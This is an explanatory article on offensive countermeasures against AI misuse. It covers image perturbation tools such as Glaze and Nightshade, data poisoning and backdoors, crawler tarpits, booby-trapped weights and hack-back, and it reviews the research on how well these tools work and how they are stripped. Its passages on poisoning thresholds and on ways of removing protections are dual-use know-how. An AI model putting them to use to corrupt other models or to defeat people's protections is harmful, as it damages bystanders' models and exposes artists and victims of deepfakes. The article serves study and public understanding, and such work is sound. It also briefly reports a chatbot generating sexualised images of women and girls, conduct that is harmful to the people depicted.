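# Offensive countermeasures against AI misuse: poisoned data, booby-trapped models and hacking back

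## What these countermeasures are and what they target

An offensive countermeasure against AI misuse is an act meant to damage, mislead or disable the tools or systems of someone who misuses artificial intelligence (AI). It goes further than blocking or reporting that person. Artists alter their pictures so that image generators learn the wrong things from them. Website owners serve nonsense to the programs that gather text for AI companies. Some researchers build models that are supposed to stop working if anyone removes their safeguards. In the most extreme cases, people break into an opponent's computers.

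Ordinary enforcement has a poor record of stopping misuse permanently. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the fight against sexual deepfakes as a game in which one image, model or app is taken down and another soon replaces it. Offensive countermeasures aim to make the misuse itself fail or become more trouble than it is worth.

### The misuse pipeline

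Misuse of AI usually takes several steps, and most countermeasures act on only one or two of them. These steps, together called the misuse pipeline, run from collecting data through training or altering a model to producing harmful or unauthorised output. A service that makes sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people made without their consent, goes through all of them. Its customer supplies photographs of a colleague or an actor, copied from social media, and gets fabricated ones back.

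The service needs an enormous collection of pictures to train its image generator and a few photographs of the person it will depict. Developers gather the training images with crawlers, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically. They then pass the images through a curation pipeline, a sequence of filters that discards duplicates and low-quality material before training begins. The filters miss some material, and Ding and colleagues point to research that found pornography, non-consensual intimate images and known child abuse material in general-purpose image datasets. The training data affects what a generator can produce. An undressing app from 2019, for example, could not produce images of men because its training data showed only women. The photographs of the person to be depicted often come from a public profile.

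A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output. Most current models learn to do this from examples, in a process called training, instead of following hand-written rules. They contain layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and the numbers that set the strength of these connections are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeated correction. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better, over billions or trillions of examples. Developing a leading general-purpose system this way costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

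A deepfake service can avoid nearly all of that expense by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) give the harmless example of fine-tuning an image generator on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Fine-tuning it on photographs of one woman instead produces a model variant that generates her likeness on request.

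Such variants are common because many image generators are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall the weights once the developer has published them. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable variants intended to depict identifiable people, with about 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of the 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% targeted women. The researchers worked from names, tags and descriptions and generated no images, so their figures measure the supply of variants, not the number of images people made with them. The figures also exclude anything shared in private groups.

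The third step is inference, which means giving the finished model an input and getting an output. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the online communities that share these tools, notes that makers of sexual deepfakes use both commercial models on the web and open models on their own machines. A company that hosts a model can filter requests and close accounts, but nobody can do this when the model runs on the user's own computer. Hosting does not always prevent misuse, however. In December 2025, users of the social network X made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, a commercial chatbot.

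Open models nevertheless seem to produce a large share of sexual deepfakes. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes. One family of open models accounted for roughly 42% of the images and another for about two thirds of the videos. These shares are approximate because detection software inferred which model had made an image.

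Victims and police usually notice nothing until the last step, distribution. In September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had taken over the web addresses of 12 sites under a court order (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The sites sold or published fake sexual videos of about 1,200 people, primarily public figures. By contrast, 55.8% of the items on the forum that Cui and colleagues studied showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of that increase arises because a site that dominated the earlier work allowed only celebrities. Even so, the potential victims clearly include people who have no publicist or lawyer and don't know that the images exist.

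The four steps are a simplification. Ding and colleagues count eleven kinds of technology involved in sexual deepfakes, including search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors. Much ordinary enforcement puts pressure on the firms that run these services, which often just moves the trade elsewhere. After Reddit banned its main deepfake community in 2018, many members moved to a site of their own.

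### Where the countermeasures act

The table places the main tactics on the pipeline.

| Countermeasure | What the defender does | Where it should take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Protective perturbation | Makes small, computed changes to an image that people barely notice and that mislead a model | Training, or running when the image is the input |
| Crawler tarpit | Feeds a crawler endless generated pages to waste its time and bandwidth | Collecting |
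| Data poisoning | Places material in training data so that the resulting model behaves worse or wrongly | Training |
| Booby-trapped weights | Releases a model with a built-in property meant to frustrate or harm whoever modifies or misuses it | Fine-tuning or running |
| Sabotaged software | Plants a fault in a program that the misuser relies on | Any step that uses the program |
| Hack-back | Enters or disrupts the misuser's computers without permission | Any step, including distribution |

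These categories overlap. Glaze and Nightshade, two tools for artists, both perturb images, but Nightshade does so to poison the models that train on them. Some poisoned data is meant to lower a model's overall quality, while some plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Booby-trapped weights can also contain a backdoor.

The tactics differ in timing more than the table can show. A tarpit can only work while the crawler is on the site. A woman who perturbs her profile pictures today can't know how someone will later use them or with which model, and the copies that crawlers took last year remain unperturbed. Booby-trapped weights also depend on what other people do later. They can only affect a deepfake service that chooses the trapped model, and people have already downloaded thousands of untrapped variants.

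Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched 931,640 Reddit posts and found 3,312 that described a concrete action against AI. In communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, image perturbation was the most common action, accounting for about a third of the action posts. Data poisoning made up 4.6% of all the actions, but its share would be higher if the researchers had not counted most posts about Nightshade as perturbation.

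### Where defence ends

Consider a website owner who finds an AI company's crawler copying the site, and who has four possible replies.

Website owners can block AI crawlers. More than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to do so by July 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. Blocking keeps the crawler out but does nothing to its operator, so it is purely defensive.

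A site owner can waste a crawler's time with a tarpit. The tarpit runs on the owner's own server and sends the crawler only pages that it requested. But its purpose is to burden the crawler, which makes it an offensive countermeasure, though a mild one. Blocking the crawler would have protected the site just as well.

Feeding errors to the crawler is harder to classify. The owner again changes only the site, but any damage would appear months later in a model on someone else's machines, and perhaps in the work of people who use that model and have never heard of the site.

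Wiping the operator's disk is offence by anyone's definition.

Under American law, whether a countermeasure is legal depends mostly on where it takes effect. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) gives companies under attack a rule of thumb that actions inside their own network are generally permissible, while those that reach beyond it carry legal risk. The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" and knowingly sending code to cause intentional damage. Disk-wiping clearly falls under that wording. The disk may also belong to someone other than the attacker, since attackers often work through hijacked machines without the owners' knowledge.

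Countermeasures are hard to classify by where they operate when the misuser copies them onto another computer. Raghavan and colleagues discuss canary tokens, which are digital tripwires that defenders hide in files. A token is lawful when it reports an intruder's address from inside the defender's network, but it may break the law if it keeps reporting after the intruder has copied the file elsewhere, even though the defender has done nothing further. Poisoned pages and booby-trapped weights are harder still to classify, because they are meant to take effect on someone else's computer and because the defender offered them to the public.

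Countermeasures also differ in whether they are legally authorised. The Manhattan seizure disabled its targets' websites, as a private hacker might have done, but a court had authorised it. Hack-back, in the narrow sense, means entering an attacker's systems without such authorisation. Security professionals now also use the term for deception inside one's own network and undercover work on criminal forums, which makes the debate about it hard to follow.

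### What counts as misuse

Almost nobody defends the example used so far. Most offensive countermeasures in use have other targets, and the people who deploy them disagree about what counts as misuse.

For many artists, misuse means that a company trained a model on their work without asking, and that the model now produces pictures in their style. Zhang and colleagues list style mimicry, lack of consent and lost work as the usual complaints. On this view, the misuser may well be a large, lawful business with a popular product.

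AI companies have a similar grievance to artists, that someone else's model learned from their output without permission. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique legitimate in general but accuses three Chinese laboratories of using it illicitly on the company's Claude models, through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It cites Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Writing in *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long-running argument over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

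Police and prosecutors use "misuse" to mean crimes, which is the most widely agreed meaning. Bengio and colleagues describe scammers who clone a relative's or an executive's voice to get money, blackmailers who threaten to publish fake intimate images, and people who generate sexual images of children.

Some activists regard AI development itself as the misuse. Futurism quotes the website of Poison Fountain, a service that supplies deliberately faulty training data: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The stated reason is that machine intelligence threatens the human species.

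Who counts as a bystander depends on which meaning one adopts. Suppose a poisoned page degrades a model that a university trained on public web text. An artist who objects only to commercial image generators would have to call this collateral harm, because the university was not the intended target, while an opponent of all AI development would consider the university's model a target too. What counts as success also depends on the meaning. A tactic that slows every AI project a little may satisfy that opponent but do nothing for the woman whose photographs are on the forum.

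### The questions and the evidence

These countermeasures raise four questions. The first is whether the tactic damages or deters the misuse, including against an adaptive adversary, who knows about it and changes methods in response. The second is what collateral harm it causes. The third is whether it is legal, which varies with the country and with who is acting. The fourth is how it affects trust in open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues point out that people adapt these models to minority languages or to medical note-taking, and that whoever builds on one inherits its flaws. If some published weights contain traps, careful users have a reason to suspect the rest.

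Theory can help assess a countermeasure's effect by working out what resources each side needs and which side moves last. It can show that a tactic must fail under certain assumptions, but no model of incentives can establish whether an unmotivated operator of a deepfake site will bother to defeat it.

Laboratory tests measure a countermeasure's effect directly by comparing results with and without it, but the experimenter picks the model, the data and the opponent, so the effect can be much smaller outside the lab. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which tools for spotting deepfakes did about 50% worse on real cases than on the usual test sets. Experiments can prove that a protection can be removed, but they can't prove that it will withstand methods the researchers didn't try.

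Field measurement is the study of tools in use. Zhang and colleagues found that poisoned pages had reached a public archive of the web, but this does not show that any model became worse as a result. Online discussion is even weaker evidence. Of the 465 threads about such tools that they examined, 57 included a claim of deployment, but these claims do not establish that the tools were deployed.

Case reports show that something happened at least once, but they are a skewed sample. Victims of AI-enabled fraud often stay quiet out of embarrassment or fear, and people who publicise sabotage have an interest in making it look effective. Official announcements also have limits. When the Manhattan office announced its seizures, it could count the domains and the people depicted on them, but it could not yet know whether the sites would reappear under other names. It said it would watch for that.

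A private company that breaks into an attacker's server violates the US statute, whatever its motives. The law is much less clear about a page of false text that a crawler fetched uninvited. The statute covers access to computers and damage to them, and its wording leaves room to argue over whether misleading a future model is either.

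## Theoretical arguments about who has the advantage

Anyone who perturbs a photograph must choose the perturbation before posting it, while whoever copies the photograph can decide years later what to do with it. This gives the copier an advantage that better perturbations reduce but don't remove. These countermeasures are also limited by how many people must take part and what a scraper stands to lose.

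### The order of moves

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, set out the timing argument for two tools, Fawkes and LowKey. Users had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times. Both tools slightly altered the portraits a person posted, so that a model trained on them would link the person's name to features the real face lacked. The model would then fail to recognise the person in an unaltered picture, such as one from a security camera.

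Users can't change a picture once someone else has a copy, so a model's trainer can keep the copy and retrain whenever a better method appears. Old copies also stay useful, because a model trained on pictures of someone aged 20 can still recognise that person at 30. If facial recognition keeps improving over that decade, the perturbation has to mislead every model that anyone builds in the meantime, because the trainer needs only one that it doesn't mislead.

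Researchers had usually treated poisoning as a single round. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes that version as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other then picks its best reply. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues added further rounds, in which users keep posting pictures and the trainer keeps them all. A new tool protects only pictures posted after its release, and the trainer can ignore those and use the old ones. Users therefore can't answer each better model with a better tool, as they would in an arms race.

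Their experiments, on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities, support this. When people had protected all their online pictures, a standard model misidentified them 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. That advantage disappeared when the researchers ran the tools on other people's pictures and trained a model on the results. Waiting for a newer model also defeated the protection. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against MagFace, a facial recognition model from March 2021 whose training took no account of Fawkes. An updated Fawkes fooled one older model every time, but only for people who had used it from the start. When half of someone's pictures carried the original protection and half the new one, the same model erred 6% of the time.

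These datasets were tidy and had one protected person at a time, which probably made the trainer's job easier, but the timing argument doesn't depend on that.

Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that someone breaks a given protection. The chance that it survives five years is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the chance that it survives the ten years in which a face stays recognisable is below 3%. The 30% is invented, and the real rate could well rise. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, found that ordinary image generators could remove several kinds of protection, and that more capable generators did it better. Pictures also share the risk, because whoever breaks a tool exposes every picture treated with it.

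The argument applies to anything the defender can't change after releasing it, including booby-trapped weights. It doesn't apply to a tarpit, because the site's owner can change it at any time. It favors the defender when people disguise their faces from a camera, because the camera's operator has to commit to a model before they choose a disguise.

### Why delay may still be worth having

A protection with a 30% yearly chance of failure would last about three years on average, which is long enough for some people. A woman whose colleague wants a fake picture of her this week benefits if the attempt fails, because the colleague may not wait for a better model. An illustrator may care mostly about this year's commissions. The timing argument is strongest where the harm stays possible for decades, as with faces.

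Poisoning can also help if it pushes a company to adopt a defence that makes its model less accurate. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) studied differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, partly by adding random noise. It made the model harder for an organised group to influence, but also less accurate.

But the burden can be small. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues preserved accuracy by keeping their most accurate model and using a resistant one only when the first had low confidence. One skilled person can also build a removal tool and share it with everyone else. Work by Pleimling and colleagues suggests that even this is becoming unnecessary, since a low-skilled user can get the same result with a general-purpose product.

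The value of delay also depends on what the person would have done without the tool. An illustrator who has to publish anyway loses little by trying it, but someone who posts pictures they would otherwise have kept offline, because the tool seems safe, ends up worse off.

### How many people it takes

One picture among billions has almost no effect on a model. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) asked how large a coordinated group must be to have a noticeable one. In their main example, freelancers use a platform whose model tags résumés with skills. Group members put the same unusual mark in their résumés and label them with the same skill. If the model learns the association, it will later assign that skill to any résumé with the mark. This is technically a backdoor, although the group wants better treatment and isn't trying to damage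 the model.

The group's success, S(α), is the probability that the trained model gives the chosen label to an ordinary example once someone adds the mark. Hardt and colleagues proved that it is at least

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-\epsilon)\Delta+\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\cdot\xi$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- α (alpha) is the group's share of the training data.
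- ξ (xi) is an upper limit on the share of ordinary data that already looks marked. A rare mark has a low ξ.
- Δ (delta) measures the competition from ordinary data. For each marked input, take the probability of its likeliest label in the ordinary data and subtract that of the group's chosen label; Δ is the largest such gap, and it can't exceed 1.
- ε (epsilon) measures how far the model is from the best possible classifier on marked inputs. The model picks the likeliest label according to probabilities that may be off by up to ε. A perfect classifier has an ε of 0, and the formula needs a value below 0.5.

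If a group supplies 1% of the data and its mark appears in 0.1% of ordinary examples, (1 − α)/α is 99. With the worst competition (Δ = 1) and a perfect classifier (ε = 0), its success is then at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90%. An imperfect classifier with an ε of 0.1 lowers this minimum to about 88%. If the classifier is perfect but the group supplies only 0.1% of the data, the minimum falls to 0.1%. The group could still succeed in that case, because the formula gives only a lower bound.

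In the experiments, small groups achieved near-perfect success by altering fewer than a hundred of almost 30,000 real résumés. Some later papers quote a version of the formula that Hardt and colleagues have since corrected. The two versions give the same result when ε is 0.

The result is encouraging for people who want a model to misbehave in one narrow situation, such as when a user asks for a particular artist's style, but much less so for people who want to spoil a model generally. If half of all ordinary examples already looked marked, the group would need about 83% of the data for the same 90% guarantee. The proof is also about classifiers, which choose among fixed labels, so it applies to image generators and chatbots only by analogy.

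### What changes when the trainer filters

The formula assumes that the trainer learns from everything it collected, in the proportions in which it arrived, which a curation pipeline is designed to prevent. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) replaces the group's share of the data with an "effective" share, which counts each example by its weight in training. If a filter discards a random 90% of the group's examples and keeps all the other data, the effective share in the worked case falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the guarantee falls from 90% to 1%.

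A good filter may do better than that, because a rare mark is also conspicuous. Under the formula, a group needs fewer members if its mark almost never appears in ordinary data, but a filter can look for an unusual pattern that recurs in hundreds of files. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality filter flagged all the planted text, though the researchers had not tried to disguise it. A group that disguises its material may have to use a more ordinary-looking mark, and therefore needs more members.

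Trainers can also take away the group's control of the labels. Captions often serve as the labels for pictures on the web, and a trainer can write new ones. Hardt and colleagues found that groups could succeed without changing labels but needed a few hundred altered résumés to do so.

Clean test data also helps the trainer. In one of Ben-Dov and colleagues' tests, the training method kept changing how much weight it gave to different examples, and the group's success rose and fell during training. When the trainer chose the version of the model that was most accurate on untouched data, the group had no success. But training methods that give extra weight to examples the model gets wrong can make a small group disproportionately powerful.

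Even without a filter, it is optimistic to assume one disciplined group, because artists use different tools and versions, and many protect only some of their work. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) reports cases in which a group's effectiveness fell from almost 100% when it acted alone to nearly 25% when a second group was active.

### Deterrence

Poisoned data that never damages a model could still be useful if fear of it kept scrapers away. This argument is based on incentives, not on observations of how scrapers behave.

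A scraper has reason to avoid a site when the damage it expects exceeds the value of the site's content. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the content is worth 1,000 dollars, that poison would do 100,000 dollars of damage if it got through, and that filters miss 5% of it. The expected damage is then 5,000 dollars multiplied by the chance that the site contains poison, so the scraper should stay away only if it estimates that chance at more than 20%. If filters miss only 1%, the expected damage is no more than the content is worth, even if the site is certain to contain poison.

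The threat also has to reach someone who would bear the damage. An organisation that gathers pages for others to train on may never see the faulty model. A company that does see it may not trace the fault to poison, let alone to a particular site. Avoiding one poisoned site also achieves little if thousands of others supply the same material, so a company has reason to spend its money on filters instead. I expect deterrence to be weaker still against a small deepfake service, because a customer who gets a bad result from a protected photograph can try another photograph.

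A secret trap can do damage but can't deter anyone, and it may damage a university's model as easily as a company's. Announcing a trap gives scrapers a reason to stay away and lets careful bystanders avoid it, but adversaries also learn what to look for. Because Fawkes and LowKey were public, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues could train a detector on the tools' output, and it caught 99.8% of the altered pictures.

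If scrapers skip a site because it contains poisoned data, a site owner who wanted them to leave has succeeded, but an activist who wanted to damage models has failed. Neither gains anything if scrapers take the content and strip out the poison.

A defender might try to get both benefits by announcing that traps exist while hiding where they are and how they work. The scraper would then have to discard the whole site or check all of it. But anyone can post such a warning without setting a trap, so scrapers have little reason to believe it without a demonstration, and a demonstration gives them a sample to study. Secrecy is also hard to combine with wide use, since a tool for half a million people can't stay hidden. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention a possible solution, in which each user's protection would depend on a secret random element, so that learning to defeat one person's would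 not help with another's. Neither tool did this, and it would not stop a trainer who waited.

### Predictions that experiments can test

If the timing argument is right, protections should work less well against models released after them than against the models they were designed for, and updating a tool should not protect pictures that are already online. A protection from several years ago that still worked against current models, including ones trained to defeat it, would be strong evidence against the argument.

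The collective-action results suggest that planting a narrow backdoor should take far less poisoned data than lowering a model's overall quality. Poisoning should work less well as filters remove more of the group's material, and the rarest marks should be the easiest to filter out. Experiments that skip the curation pipeline will therefore tend to overstate the effect of poisoning on a commercial model.

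Deterrence needs a different test, because laboratory experiments can measure damage to a model but not a company's decision to stay away. If announced traps deter crawlers, sites that announce them should get fewer crawler visits than similar sites that don't, and visits should fall after the announcement. Secret traps should not affect visits until someone discovers them.

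## Experiments on protective image perturbations

Image perturbations are easier to test than most of these countermeasures, because anyone can download the tools, protect a few pictures and try to misuse the protected copies. The tools' developers reported that protection worked more than 90% of the time. Other researchers have since found much weaker protection, usually because they used different models or software from the developers or tried to remove the perturbation first.

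### How a tool computes a perturbation

Most of the generators in these tests are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing noise step by step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open-weight models, works on features rather than directly on pixels. A part called the encoder turns a picture into these features, a long list of numbers that describe its content, colours and style. Pictures that look alike normally have similar features. But the encoder also responds to faint patterns that people overlook, so someone can make a picture that looks like one thing and has the features of another.

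*Glaze* (2023), the paper behind a tool that University of Chicago researchers made for artists, sets this out as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\,\Phi(t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\delta|<p$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the original picture and δ (delta) is the perturbation, so x + δ is the picture that the artist posts.
- Φ (phi) is the encoder, and Φ(x + δ) stands for the features of the posted picture.
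- t is a target picture, whose features the posted picture should imitate.
- Dist is the distance between two sets of features.
- |δ| measures how much the perturbation changes the picture's appearance to a person, and p is the limit on that change.

The tool looks for the change that brings the picture's features closest to the target's while staying too small to bother a viewer. Starting from the original picture, it calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the distance between the two sets of features. It makes the changes that reduce this distance, trims any that exceed the size limit, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The first version of Glaze took about a minute per picture on a graphics card and seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

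Suppose the features were only two numbers, one for subject and one for style. The artist's picture is at (3, 2) and the target is at (3, 8), so the distance between them is 6. If the best perturbation within the limit moves the picture to (3, 6), the distance falls to 2, and a model trained on the picture learns the right subject in mostly the wrong style. These numbers are invented, and real encoders have no single number for style.

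That made the choice of target important. Fawkes and LowKey, the tools for hiding faces from recognition software, performed poorly when the Chicago researchers tried them against image generators. A facial recognition model keeps mainly the features that identify a person, but a generator's encoder keeps far more, because the generator must be able to redraw the whole picture. The older tools used up the limit on visible changes by altering features such as an object's shape and position. Glaze's target is a copy of the artist's own picture that software has repainted in another style, such as Van Gogh's. The two pictures differ mainly in style, so the perturbation acts mainly on style.

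### What each tool tries to spoil

Glaze defends against someone who fine-tunes a generator on one artist's work. If it succeeds, a person who asks for that artist's style gets a different style, and nobody else's results change. Mist, another tool for artists, has the same purpose. Anti-DreamBooth, designed to stop fake pictures of a particular person, also gives some protection against style imitation.

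Nightshade, from the same Chicago group as Glaze, is meant to damage the model for everyone who uses it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) gives the example of a dog picture that still looks like a dog to people but has features close to a cat's. A model that trains on enough such pictures will draw cats when any user asks for a dog. The effect resembles a backdoor whose trigger is an everyday word. The damage can also spread to related words, such as "wolf" and "puppy", because the model represents them similarly to "dog".

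PhotoGuard and UnGANable protect a single photograph from manipulation by a model that has already been trained, without changing the model. PhotoGuard protects against generators that edit pictures according to written requests. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) explains that one version can shift the photograph's features towards those of a plain grey image, so the editor receives features that contain little information about the photograph. UnGANable protects faces from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. To alter a face with such a network, a deepfake maker first searches for the internal code from which the network would reproduce that face. UnGANable's perturbation leads the search to the wrong code, so the result no longer looks like the person.

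Of these tools, PhotoGuard and UnGANable come closest to what people on deepfake forums need. Glaze and Nightshade mostly help people who object to AI training.

### The developers' own tests

The Chicago team tested Glaze on four working artists, who each supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pictures, and on 195 historical painters. They fine-tuned a generator on most of an artist's pictures and had it produce new ones in the same style. Other artists then saw imitations of 13 of these artists next to originals and rated how well Glaze had protected each style. For the working artists, they rated the protection successful 94.3% of the time when the pictures carried Glaze and 4.6% of the time when they didn't. The success rate with Glaze was slightly lower for historical painters, probably because the generator could already imitate their styles.

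Raters still judged Glaze successful 87.2% of the time when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected, and more than 85% of the time when the researchers tried several ways of removing the perturbation. A commercial imitation service did no better against Glaze than the researchers' own models.

The raters counted a clumsy, distorted imitation as a success for Glaze. That is reasonable, because a bad copy is unlikely to take an artist's customers. But it means some of the protection came from lower picture quality, and anyone who found a way to restore the quality could undo that part of the protection.

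Nightshade's developers reasoned that even a collection of hundreds of millions of pictures contains relatively few of any one thing, so a poisoner has few unpoisoned pictures to outweigh. They reported in 2023 that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's response to one prompt. The model was new at the time. In one example, 50 pictures that linked "car" to the features of a cow would probably make the model draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. The poisoners didn't need access to the model's internals.

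This agrees with the theoretical result that a small group can have a large effect on one narrow behaviour. But the 50 or 100 pictures must reach training with their perturbations intact, so artists may have to post many more.

### Tests by people trying to defeat the tools

IMPRESS, the first method built specifically to strip protections such as Glaze, appeared in 2023. Its developers reported success, but Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the code and found several limitations, which they described in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. They objected that the evaluation relied on automatic scores instead of human judgement, and that the method had little effect for artists who weren't already famous.

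*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that answered both objections. The researchers chose five historical and five contemporary artists and protected 18 of each artist's pictures with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures, either directly or after using one of four methods to remove the protection, and generated pictures for ten prompts. Five people compared each result with an imitation made from the artist's unprotected work.

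The score is the share of votes for the imitation made from protected art. It would be about 50% if the protection made no difference and close to zero if it worked perfectly.

Glaze scored about 30% before anyone tried to remove it. Hönig and colleagues calculated that the developers' original results equalled at most 10% on the same scale. They attributed the gap to small differences between their fine-tuning software and the developers', and an artist has no control over which software a forger uses. With the best removal method, the median score was above 40% for all three tools. Scores were similar for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%).

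A score of 40% means the protection still had some effect, since raters preferred the imitation from unprotected art three times out of five. Protection also held up much better for some artists than for others, often because the model imitated them badly even from unprotected pictures. Hönig and colleagues found that a forger who tried all four methods and kept the best result could outdo the ordinary imitation from unprotected art, but this compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt.

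The raters were online workers, not artists. Most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the tools' weaknesses. The researchers argue that ordinary people's judgement also matters because they are potential customers. This seems right for commissions, but less so for an artist's standing among other artists.

The most successful of these removal methods used only techniques that already existed when the tools came out. This leaves artists worse off than the timing argument requires, because a forger didn't have to wait for new techniques.

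#### Detecting poisoned pictures

A company that gathers billions of pictures, unlike a forger with 18, first has to find the altered ones. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a program to do this, using examples they made with the publicly available protection tools. The program recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones, and it could also remove the perturbation.

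The absence of false alarms matters as much as the detection rate, because almost all the pictures a company collects are clean. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, the company would lose ten million pictures from a collection of a billion.

Without a filter, 100 Nightshade pictures aimed at the same word would be enough. If a filter misses 0.02% of poisoned pictures, people would have to post about 500,000 for 100 to get through. That estimate assumes that the company runs such a filter, that the filter works as well on the open web as in the laboratory, and that nobody changes Nightshade in response.

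Martin and colleagues examined why software detects the perturbations so easily when people hardly see them. They found that Glaze and Nightshade produce regular patterns that follow the picture's structure, rather than something closer to random noise. Applying two protections in succession made a protected picture easier to detect, so an artist who uses both for extra safety may end up less safe.

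The LightShed team gives its code only to researchers who ask for it, which limits casual use but wouldn't stop a large company from building its own version.

#### General-purpose generators as removal tools

Pleimling and colleagues showed that ordinary image generators can remove protections. They ran eight case studies on six schemes. Four are watermarks or similar marks that help an owner trace a picture. Only UnGANable and Mist are meant to make the misuse itself fail, so their results matter most here.

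For UnGANable, the researchers used only faces that the tool had protected completely, so none of the manipulated faces initially matched the real person. After treatment with the best open model, 77.8% matched. A simple method that UnGANable's developers had already tested achieved 63%, which suggests that the protection was weak before the newer generators were available.

The Mist test used 19 pictures by Van Gogh. With the protection in place, an automatic classifier ranked Van Gogh among the three most likely styles for 1.3% of the imitations. That share rose to 48.2% after processing with a tool designed to remove the protection, and to 74.6% after processing with an ordinary generator. Van Gogh is an easy case because his work appears many times in most generators' training data, so the result is weaker evidence about illustrators with small followings.

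The researchers also ran a user study with cat pictures protected by Mist, which was supposed to stop a model from learning what a cat looked like. After a commercial generator had cleaned these pictures, participants judged that more than 80% of the new pictures made from them fitted the description better than pictures made from unprotected originals. The researchers also found that LightShed, which is very good at detecting Nightshade, did not remove Mist well.

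This study was small, with 15 people in one part and six in the other. It also found no significant difference between pictures made from unprotected originals and pictures made from originals with Mist intact. Either there were too few comparisons to detect Mist's effect or Mist had little effect, so the study is weak evidence about removal. The results for UnGANable and Van Gogh don't depend on this study.

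Pleimling and colleagues then tried to build perturbations that could withstand their own removal method. With UnGANable, the protection survived on only three of 17 images. A similar attempt with one of the tracing marks also failed. These two attempts, by people who had not designed the original schemes, show that the obvious repair doesn't work, but another repair might.

### When the protection meets a different model

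Whoever computes a perturbation must choose an encoder to compute it against, and the misuser may use a different one. *Glaze* reported little loss of protection when the encoders differed, with raters still judging it successful more than 90% of the time. More recent tests on image editing are much less encouraging.

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six protections, including PhotoGuard and Mist, in 2,100 editing tasks on portraits, objects and animals. They compared edits of each protected picture with edits of the clean original. Passing the protected picture through a generator with a different design brought the edits much closer to the clean ones. The average squared pixel error fell to between a half and a quarter of its previous level (an improvement of 3 to 6 decibels), and a measure of the difference between the two sets of edits as a whole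 fell by 50% to 70%.

Zhao and colleagues point out that failure has worse consequences here than in facial recognition. A perturbation that fails against one recognition model stays in the picture and might work against another. But if it fails against a generator, the generator redraws the picture without it, and the new copy has no protection against any model. This can also happen by accident, when someone uses a different editor from the one the protection's designer had in mind.

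Protection may not stop an edit even when nobody removes the perturbation or switches to a different model. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) tested several protection methods on photographs and artworks, and in most cases the edited picture still matched the prompt. An edit of a protected photograph can look quite different from an edit of the unprotected one and still be good enough for someone who wants a fake.

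*PREEMPT* (2026) reports more favorable results for the protections. They mostly survived the kinds of processing that images commonly undergo when people share them. The paper also measured how well they protected against editing, using a similarity score on which lower numbers mean stronger protection. Edits of unprotected pictures averaged 0.729, compared with 0.469 for Mist, 0.453 for PhotoGuard and 0.270 for AdvDM, the most effective method.

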